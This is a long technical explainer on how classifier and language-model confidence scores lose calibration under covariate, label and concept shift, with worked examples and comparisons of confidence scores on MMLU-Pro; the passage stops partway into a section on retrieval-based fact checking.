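# Calibration of classifier confidence under distribution shift: tests on fact checking, sentiment, MMLU and MMLU-Pro

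## What calibration is and why a change of data breaks it

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. The idea comes from forecasting, where a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, an automatic fact checker is calibrated if about 80% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

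Calibration matters when people act on a classifier's confidence scores. A newsroom might publish every verdict scored above 0.95 and send the rest to an editor, but this rule is only as reliable as the scores. Developers measure calibration on one collection of examples and then run the classifier on another. Scores that matched accuracy on the first collection often don't match it on the second, usually because they are too high, and the scores alone are not enough to detect the mismatch.

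### From logits to a confidence score

A classifier takes an input, here a piece of text, and picks one label from a fixed list. If the classifier is a neural network, its last layer computes one raw number for each label, the logit. Logits can be of any size and either sign, so a further step, the softmax function, converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label k is

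pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a fact-checking classifier has the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and computes logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0 for a claim. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10.04, gives probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The classifier answers "supported", and its confidence score is the largest probability, 0.74. There are other ways to get a confidence score from a language model, such as asking it to state one in words, and the definition of calibration applies to all of them.

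Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that definition as a conditional probability:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A calibrated classifier should be right on 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8. This version of calibration concerns only the top answer. A stricter version applies to each label separately, so that 30% of all claims with a score of 0.3 for "refuted" are refuted. The strictest applies to the whole list of scores at once. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that the stricter versions need many more labelled examples, which is why machine-learning researchers mostly settle for the top answer.

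The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which groups answers by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of right answers in each group against confidence. A calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. When Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image classifiers, an old five-layer network lay close to the diagonal, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many answers each group holds, so a large gap may concern very few cases. Single-number summaries take the number of cases into account. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over the groups, weighted by group size, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome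 over all answers.

Calibration differs from both accuracy and ranking. If half the claims in a collection are true, a program that answers "true" to everything with a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) note that any strictly increasing adjustment of the scores preserves their order. A system can therefore rank all its good answers above its bad ones even if all its probabilities are wrong.

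*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current language models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern matters when the mix of easy and hard questions changes.

Most of the tests below use four tasks. In fact checking, the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is not enough to settle it. In sentiment classification, it decides whether a text, typically a review, expresses a positive or negative opinion. MMLU consists of four-option, exam-style questions from 57 subjects. MMLU-Pro has harder questions that need more reasoning, with up to ten options each.

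### Three ways the data can change

The definition above contains a probability, which depends on the population over which it is calculated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of calibration in language models, stresses that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution". Afrin and Shihab likewise treat calibration as local to a distribution rather than as a property of the model. Strictly speaking, then, a claim that a classifier is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of data.

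Developers train a classifier and adjust its confidence on data from the source distribution, then use it on data from the target distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. For an input x and its correct label y, the joint probability P(x, y) can be factored as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y). In each standard kind of shift, one factor in one of these products changes while the other stays fixed.

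Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, when a fact checker trained on claims about films and athletes is applied to claims about medicine, the topics change but the correct verdict on any particular claim stays the same.

Under label shift, the frequency of the classes, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a checker might be tuned on a collection in which half the claims are true, then used on viral posts of which a fifth are true. This is label shift if the true posts resemble the true claims in the collection and the false posts resemble the false ones. *FEVER* (2018), a standard benchmark of claims written from Wikipedia pages, has something close to label shift between its training set and its other sets. The training set has 80,035 supported, 29,775 refuted and 35,639 undecidable claims,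 or 55%, 20% and 25%, while the development and test sets each hold equal numbers of the three. The shift is not purely one of labels, because *FEVER* also keeps each Wikipedia page within a single set, so the topics differ as well.

Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. The claim "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" was true in 2019 and has been false since February 2020, though its wording is the same. For sentiment, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

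*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as other names for concept shift. Real changes of data rarely involve only one kind of shift. A new source of claims will usually bring both new topics and a different share of false claims. If the source is recent enough, some earlier verdicts will usually be out of date too.

A label shift can also be a covariate shift. If the text of a claim fully determines its verdict, making false claims more common changes how often each text appears but not the verdict on any text. The two kinds of shift differ only when the same text can carry different labels, as with an ambiguous review that some readers would call positive and others negative.

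### Calibration is an average over unlike inputs

Covariate shift can make a classifier's confidence wrong even though neither the right answers nor the classifier has changed. This happens because calibration holds only on average over all the inputs that share a score.

Take a fact checker that gives a score of 0.8 to two kinds of claim. Say that one kind concerns dates of famous events, where the checker is right 90% of the time, and the other concerns economic statistics, where it is right 70% of the time. On a source distribution with equal numbers of each, the share of right answers at this score is

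0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

and the checker is perfectly calibrated there. Now let the target distribution hold 10% claims about dates and 90% claims about statistics. The share becomes

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.72

Only the mix of claims has changed. The score is still 0.8, each claim has the same correct label, and the checker gives each claim the same answer as before.

| Share of claims about dates | Accuracy at a score of 0.8 | Result |
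|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | underconfident |
| 90% | 88% | underconfident |
| 50% | 80% | calibrated |
| 10% | 72% | overconfident |
| 0% | 70% | overconfident |

A change of mix can cause an error of at most 10 points in either direction here, because the checker's accuracy is 10 points above the score on one kind and 10 points below it on the other. If the checker had been right on 100% of one kind and 60% of the other, the reliability diagram on the source would have looked the same, but the error could have reached 20 points.

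Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point with a medical example. A calibrated classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everybody has it and another in which 20% do. This spread of true probabilities behind a single score is called grouping loss. Under squared error, the loss that a better classifier could avoid is the sum of the calibration loss and the grouping loss, and a reliability diagram shows only the calibration loss. In the example of dates and statistics, the calibration loss on the source is zero and the grouping loss is 0.01, the average squared distance of 0.9 and 0.7 from 0.8.

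Therefore, no adjustment of the scores alone can fix the problem in advance. Any such adjustment maps a score of 0.8 to the same number for both kinds of claim, and the best number for the source distribution is 0.8.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this spread in Mistral-7B. They asked the model for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by how consistently the model repeated it. Over the whole set, the reliability curve lay near the diagonal. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Someone who tested this system on the full list and then used it for a directory of Indian scientists would have gotten badly calibrated probabilities despite the good reliability diagram.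 Mistral-7B is now an old and small model, so the example is better evidence of the mechanism than of how large the effect is in current models.

There is newer evidence on that, from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They did not fix the groups beforehand. For each input they wanted the local error

δ(x) = P(correct | x) − confidence(x)

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single answer reveals little about it, since an answer is simply right or wrong. They therefore trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors near one another, and averaged the difference between outcome and confidence over each input's neighbours. They first tried the method on artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one correct. The overall diagram suggested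 near calibration, and the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones.

They then applied it to twelve base language models (models not further trained to follow instructions) on four datasets that included MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the worst region they found had a calibration error at least 0.06 higher than that of the whole test set. On average, these regions held 41% of the test examples. In several model families, the unevenness grew with model size. Other combinations were about equally overconfident everywhere, which should be easier to correct because one correction would then suit any mix of inputs.

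The same reasoning helps explain why shifts tend to produce overconfidence. Developers train and tune on the source data, so the inputs that become more common after a shift are often ones the model handles worse than its confidence scores suggest. Moore's finding about hard and easy tasks supports this explanation. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, the two errors can cancel on a mixed test, but a target with more hard questions would leave the model overconfident overall. A shift towards easier inputs would produce underconfidence, as the table shows, and this does happen.

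*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) proposes a replacement for softmax and reports that the other calibration methods examined did "quite poorly" at high probabilities under even modest shifts. It attributes this to averaging, because those methods pool inputs that resemble the training data with inputs that do not. The paper is comparing rivals with its own method, but the explanation agrees with the arithmetic above.

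### When the classes or their meaning change

A worked example of label shift starts with a fact checker calibrated on a source where half the claims are true. Of 1,000 claims from this source, 500 are true and 500 are false. Suppose the checker gives a score of 0.8 for "true" to 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. That is 200 true claims and 50 false ones, so 80% of the 250 claims with this score are true, as calibration requires.

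Now take 1,000 claims of which a fifth are true. The inputs within each class look the same as before, so 40% of the 200 true claims and 10% of the 800 false claims still get a score of 0.8 for "true". That is 80 claims from each class, so only half of the claims with this score are true, and the right score would be 0.5.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. With even odds at the outset, the whole factor of 4 must come from the text of the claim. When a fifth of claims are true the starting odds are 1 to 4, and 4 × ¼ = 1, which is even odds. In general, if the share of true claims moves from π to π′, a calibrated score p for "true" should become

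p′ = p·(π′/π) / [ p·(π′/π) + (1 − p)·(1 − π′)/(1 − π) ]

The rule predicts a sizeable effect on *FEVER*. A classifier calibrated for the label proportions of the training set might give a claim 0.8 for "supported" and 0.1 for each of the other two labels. On the balanced test set, the 0.8 should be about 0.62, if we ignore the change of topics.

Top-answer calibration can miss this kind of failure. Suppose the checker in the example is symmetric, so that 40% of false claims receive "false" with a confidence of 0.8 and 10% of true claims receive it by mistake. After the shift, 320 false claims and 20 true ones get that verdict, so it is right 94% of the time. The verdict "true" with the same confidence is right 50% of the time. Together, the two verdicts are right in 400 of 500 cases, or exactly 80%. A reliability diagram for top answers would look perfect even though the scores for "false"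 were much too low and those for "true" much too high. Tests of a fact checker or a sentiment classifier under label shift should therefore also include a diagram for each predicted label.

No such calculation can correct for concept shift, because the necessary information is only in the new labels. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without some assumption about how labels depend on inputs in the target, no procedure that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration. They construct two target distributions that are indistinguishable without labels, and show that every procedure has a calibration error of at least ¼ on one of them.

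Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration when the data change. If accuracy and average confidence differ, the calibration error is at least as large as that difference, but calibration can also fail when the two match. Suppose a grading model gives half the answers it grades a 0.25 chance of being correct and the other half a 0.75 chance, and both numbers are right on the source data. If the rates swap on the target data, the overall share of correct answers is still 50% and average confidence is still 0.5, but every score is wrong by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same change in accuracy can occur with a target calibration error of either 0 or ½. They also tested how well changes in accuracy track calibration failures across thirteen grading models and eight kinds of task. In the main experiment, the change in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with how badly a transferred adjustment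 did (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

### Confidence far from the training data

So far the inputs have been of familiar kinds in unfamiliar proportions. Often the target data also contains inputs unlike anything in the source data. The softmax formula does not ensure that the probabilities become more even on these inputs, moving towards ⅓ each for three labels.

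Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 0.993, and so do logits of −5 and −10. Confidence can therefore be high even when the network finds little evidence for any label. Softmax also has no "none of these" option, so a sentiment classifier that receives a recipe must still assign "positive" and "negative" probabilities that sum to 1. Training constrains the logits near the training examples but leaves them mostly unconstrained elsewhere.

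Training also pushes the logits apart. According to Guo and colleagues, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In their image experiments, test accuracy kept improving during this phase while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up. ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters an outermost region and stays there. From then on, the logits and the differences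 between them change in proportion to α. If the difference between two logits is α itself, a two-label softmax gives a confidence of 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The theorem requires only that no two labels have the same linear part in a region, which should be true of a normally trained network.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, so confidence still approaches 1, but farther from the data. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because these answers have high confidence. Making the network Bayesian, so that it averages over many plausible settings of its weights, helps only in part. According to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a common approximation brings the limit below 1, but not necessarily down to an even split. However, Hein and colleagues also prove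 that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, approach equal probabilities for all labels far from the data.

The theorem does not carry straight over to text, because it needs inputs that can be scaled up without limit, and a sentence cannot be. Hein and colleagues say that it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove for infinitely wide networks that a single such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. For transformers, the position of the step matters. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent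 In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that normalisation just before the final readout bounds the prediction, whereas normalisation inside the layers does not suffice, because residual connections carry unnormalised values past it.

The logits of a standard transformer classifier are therefore bounded, so its confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. However, with two labels, a difference of 5 between the logits already gives a confidence of 0.993, and none of these results rules out a difference that large. Only the weaker point about softmax still holds for text, namely that it compares the labels with one another and does not measure how familiar the input is.

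### When a shift does no harm

Some shifts leave calibration intact. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a paper from May 2026, worked out exactly which covariate shifts do. Write c(x) for the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is right. Under covariate shift c(x) is the same function in source and target, since neither the classifier nor the right labels have changed. Their expectation consistency condition, in its version for top answers, is

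E_source[ c(x) | confidence = p ] = E_target[ c(x) | confidence = p ], for every p

Because the score is a function of the input, the share of right answers at a given score is the average of c(x), the chance that input x is answered correctly, over all inputs with that score. Accuracy at every score is therefore the same in the source and the target if and only if this average is the same in both at every score.

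The fact checker with claims about dates and statistics violates the condition, because the average falls from 0.80 to 0.72. It would have met the condition if it had been right on 80% of both kinds of claim, since no change in their proportions could then have moved the average. More generally, a classifier with no grouping loss stays calibrated under any covariate shift, as long as the target brings no new inputs that break the pattern. The condition can also hold because changes offset each other. If there were a third kind of claim on which the checker was right 80% of the time, and its share grew while the other two shrank by equal amounts, the average would stay at 0.80 even if the mix changed a great deal. The symmetric checker from the label-shift example also meets the condition for top answers, provided the text of each claim determines its verdict, but it doesn't for the verdict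 "true" taken alone.

The condition does not restrict how often each score occurs, so it is much weaker than requiring source and target inputs to have the same distribution. If the target data is full of difficult claims, the classifier may give many more scores of 0.6 and far fewer of 0.9. Accuracy and average confidence then fall together, as they should with a good confidence score, and calibration is unaffected.

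The condition preserves the calibration error, whatever its size. Dong and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. The inputs −1 and 1 both get a score of 0.75 for one of the two labels, and for both the true probability of that label is 0.5. About 73% of the inputs with this score are at −1 in the source, and about 27% are in the target. The label is right half the time in both, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.25 before and after the shift. A good result on the target needs both the condition and good calibration on the source.

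In their experiments with image classifiers, the condition clearly did not hold. After they calibrated networks on the source, the ECE was 1.5% on the source and 16.2% on the target for handwritten and street-number digits, 3.8% and 22.3% for a move from drawings and paintings to photographs, and 1.5% and 55.8% for a move from photographs to sketches with 1,000 classes. These are large visual changes, and the figures should not be read as forecasts for text.

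The condition is also hard to check, since c(x) is unknown for any single input. Dong and colleagues estimate it with an extra output layer trained on labelled source data, and build a training loss on the estimate. Part of the original difficulty remains, because the estimate must also hold for target inputs, where nobody has tested it. They also assume that the correct labels have not changed. For the claim about British membership of the European Union, c(x) differs before and after 2020, so a fact checker can pass a test that uses only the old labels and still be wrong.

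## Choosing the confidence score to test

A classifier with a softmax layer over its labels has an obvious confidence score, the largest probability. The choice is less obvious for a language model that answers in text, because its softmax covers a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and its answer may follow a page of reasoning. A tester can use the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or run the model repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. These scores can differ by tens of percentage points for the same answer, so each needs its own calibration test.

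### Five scores and what they cost

| Score | How to compute it | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | probability of the chosen label or letter, divided by the total for all options | token probabilities | none |
| Stated number | a confidence from 0 to 100 that the model writes with its answer | text only | a few tokens |
| Hedging words | a second model reads "probably" or "I think" and rates the certainty from 0 to 1 | text only | one call to the second model |
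| P(True) | probability of the token "True" when a new prompt asks whether the answer is right | token probabilities | one short call |
| Agreement | share of repeated samples that give the same answer | text only | nine more full responses, for ten samples |

For the first score, the prompt ends where the answer letter should come. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.06 to C and 0.02 to D, and the other 0.20 to tokens that are not options. Dividing A's probability by the options' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.675. The same method works for "supported" and "refuted" if each label has a one-token code.

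The division can hide the fact that a model has not followed the format. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the total probability of the four letters before the division. With their best prompt, the total averaged 0.99 for models trained to follow instructions, but only 0.24 for base models. Their software returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and for one base model the letters were not among them. The total for the options is worth recording along with the score.

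Some providers don't supply token probabilities. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that many companies now offer their models only through an API, which favours scores that need only text. Where an API returns log-probabilities, the score is the exponential of the log-probability of the answer letter, as in *I-CALM* (2026) for GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro. Scores read from a model's hidden states and models trained to state their confidence both need training data and are a separate subject.

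Text-only scores have their own weakness, which is that a program may not be able to find the number in the response. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 problems from the AIME mathematics competition and got a readable number for three of them.

### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

In the broadest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. They used a single prompt to request a short step-by-step analysis, an option letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording where the model was unsure. They took all three scores from the same response, so differences between the scores cannot come from different answers.

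The first score was the confidence number the model stated. For the second, they deleted that number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate the certainty of the remaining text. They checked Llama 4 Maverick on invented sentences with 13 hedging phrases, and it gave higher ratings to phrases that expressed more certainty. They list the small size of this check as a limitation.

The third score used token probabilities, though not in the way described above. It was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all n tokens in the response:

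confidence = exp( (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ )

The answer letter's probability has little effect on this score. In a 100-token response where every other token has a probability of 0.95, the score is 0.950 if the letter's probability is 0.99 and 0.939 if it is 0.30. The score mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, so the study is weak evidence about answer-letter probabilities.

Tao and colleagues measured calibration with the ECE and ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives some of their results.

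| Model | Accuracy | Stated number: ECE / AUROC | Token score: ECE / AUROC | Hedging words: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
| Grok-3 beta | 0.774 | 0.081 / 0.790 | 0.164 / 0.703 | 0.097 / 0.774 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.356 / 0.763 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.320 / 0.712 | 0.363 / 0.572 | 0.299 / 0.732 |
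| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.840 | 0.073 / 0.764 | 0.072 / 0.785 | 0.068 / 0.765 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.218 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.099 / 0.733 | 0.042 / 0.791 | 0.092 / 0.726 |

Averaged over all models, hedging words did best on both ECE and AUROC, by roughly 10% over the next best score, but they were not the best choice for every model. The token score was much better calibrated for GPT-4.1, and the stated number was better for Grok-3. Hedging also had an accidental advantage in small models, which often ignored the required format. The judge rated those responses as uncertain, and most of them were wrong, which raised hedging's AUROC. This is why its AUROC was higher for the smallest Qwen3 model than for the 32-billion-parameter one. For hedging, ECE and AUROC were nearly uncorrelated across models.

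Larger models had lower calibration errors, though the gains shrank among the largest. For the confidence that models state as a number, most of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy. A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. For Qwen3's stated confidence, this upper limit stays between 0.90 and 0.93 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.70. The larger models apparently state about the same confidence as the small ones but are right more often.

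The choice of confidence score matters a great deal under distribution shift. If a score stays near 0.9 regardless of the question, each point of accuracy lost on the target distribution adds a point of calibration error.

Reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before it answers, lowered the ECE of all three scores in Qwen3. Accuracy also rose, from 0.587 to 0.840 in the 8-billion-parameter model, while the ceiling on stated confidence hardly moved (0.907 and 0.913). Higher accuracy may therefore explain some of the drop in ECE, although Tao and colleagues present it as a gain that does not need higher accuracy. The improvement in ranking is stronger evidence of a real gain. AUROC for the token score rose from 0.572 to 0.785, and AUROC does not rise automatically with accuracy.

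Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from missing data. Tao and colleagues dropped responses from which they could not extract an answer and a confidence, 17% on average. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering, presumably on the harder questions. The paper gives the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode as 67% in the text but 88% in the results table. The figures may differ because one counts missing answers as wrong and the other excludes them.

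Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, did little harm, with most changes within 5%. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of the token score went from 0.292 to 0.291 with one method and to 0.319 with another. The subject of the questions made more difference. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology, so a score that separates right from wrong answers on science questions may do so less well on legal ones.

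In a smaller comparison on Qwen3, Tao and colleagues also tested agreement among ten samples as a confidence score. At 32 billion parameters, its ECE was 0.082, against 0.149 for the best of the three scores that need less compute, and its AUROC was 0.817 against 0.705. Agreement was still poorly calibrated on the smallest model, with an ECE of 0.334.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

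Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example responses and by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks approve. The loss for next-token prediction is lowest when the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, and imitation training uses the same loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues from this that models should be calibrated after either kind of training, but finds no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

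The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), whose calibration curves show that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) nevertheless found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability.

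Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 analysis on base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several providers. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Instruction tuning made the ECE worse in most model families because, as the plots showed, many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Mistral's models were an exception. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites one proposed explanation, that training towards preferred answers lowers the probability of alternatives that could also be correct.

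Müller and colleagues call this pattern polarisation and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model may still give lower scores to its wrong answers, and temperature scaling can then help. If every score is 0.99, no rescaling can identify which answers should have scored lower. The ECE can be low despite polarisation when the source distribution is easy. With an accuracy of 97%, a constant score of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, but if accuracy falls to 60% on the target, the ECE rises to 0.39. A histogram of the scores would have shown the polarisation before the shift.

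Tao and colleagues tested both the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 at six sizes. The base model had the lower ECE on the token score at every size, for example 0.324 against 0.418 at 4 billion parameters. Post-training did improve the stated numbers. They write that it improved all three of their scores, which seems to conflict with these token-score results.

In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues compared other scores on 685,000 long responses from twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Stated confidence mostly took a few high values, which had no visible relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. P(True) was often near 1 for both right and wrong answers, as expected if the underlying token probabilities are polarised. Agreement among ten samples tracked accuracy well across models and datasets. Multiple-choice questions needed 40 responses each, because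 the experiment tested each of the four options separately. Agreement also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, and on open questions it needs a reliable way to tell which answers mean the same thing.

### The order of the scores is not stable

Two large studies favour agreement among samples, but Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a different order on MMLU-Pro in *REHEARSE*. They compared a stated number, agreement among five samples, and a self-check much like P(True) on four models. The self-check had the lowest ECE on all four. In the same order, the ECEs were 0.172, 0.151 and 0.139 for o3-mini, and 0.234, 0.319 and 0.195 for gpt-oss-20B. The prompts apparently did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the models may often have repeated the same quick guess across the five samples. That could explain why the result differs from the two large studies, though nobody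 has tested it directly.

Other comparisons are no more consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three scores on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, all the differences were within the margin of error. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro and found that their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the order of stated and token confidence can change with the measuring procedure, even when the answers are identical.

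A shift can also change how the scores rank. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated numbers with token probabilities on AfriMMLU, a version of MMLU in African languages. The two had about the same ECE in English. In the African languages, ECE was 0.561 for stated numbers and 0.429 for token probabilities, and the difference remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer. A tester with only English data would have had no reason to prefer either score. It therefore makes sense to test at least two scores under shift, including agreement if the budget allows, and to keep the prompt fixed throughout.

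### Models that reason before they answer

If a model reasons before it answers, the meaning of its confidence score depends on when the prompt asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a score requested before the reasoning, which estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, from one requested after the answer, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. The score requested after the answer is the one to test for deciding whether to publish or reject that answer.

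The token probability of the final letter looks like a natural choice for that second quantity, but it is often close to 1. By the time the model reaches the letter, the reasoning usually contains the decision, and the letter only copies it. For a question x, reasoning z and answer a,

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | x, z)

Reading the answer letter's probability after one response gives P(a | x, z) for a single reasoning trace z. Suppose seven out of ten traces conclude B and three conclude C, each with a final-letter probability of 0.99. Every response then shows 0.99, although the model reaches B only 70% of the time. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model produces, and repeated sampling measures it through how often the answers agree. This may be why agreement kept working for Müller and colleagues when token probabilities did not.

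*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect in three small Qwen3 models. Before further training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 67% of common-sense questions correctly with an ECE of 0.299, and most of its scores were near 1. Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers raised accuracy to 74% but left the scores near 1, with an ECE of 0.244. Supervised training on the answer letter alone, without reasoning, gave 69% accuracy and an ECE of 0.074. On a second set of questions, not used in training, the ECE was still lower after supervised training (0.046) than after reinforcement learning (0.115).

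*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. The models reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. The probability of the first answer was meaningful, but from the second round on it was close to 1. Reasoning that mentioned the chosen answer more often also tended to raise its final probability, even when that answer was wrong.

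Not all reasoning models behave this way. Müller and colleagues found polarised letter probabilities in gpt-oss and Magistral, but more evenly spread ones in DeepSeek-R1 models and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose reasoning weighed several options. The pattern varied more by provider than by model size. Yaldiz and colleagues saw extreme scores in smaller Qwen3 models, so even a model's family does not reliably predict how its scores are distributed.

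Asking the model to state a number after its answer is the alternative that takes little compute. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) told models to assess their confidence while reasoning and write it down after the answer. Some rarely assessed it until the researchers forced the step. Reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning. It is less clear how much of such gains comes from better judgement of confidence. When Fang and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step, the average ECE of stated numbers fell from 0.311 to 0.166, but accuracy rose by 0.143, which could account for nearly all of the 0.145 drop.

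More reasoning may not help further. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made a model overestimate how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. They did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers, so this is only indirect evidence.

### When the verdict depends on retrieved evidence

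A fact checker often has two parts. A retriever searches a collection for relevant sentences, and a reader decides whether they support the claim. The reader's softmax gives the probability of a verdict given those sentences. If the retriever finds the wrong sentences, this probability can be unjustifiably high.

Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, wrote the confidence of the whole system as a sum over possible sets of evidence D:

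P(verdict | claim) = Σ_D P(D | claim) · P(verdict | claim, D)

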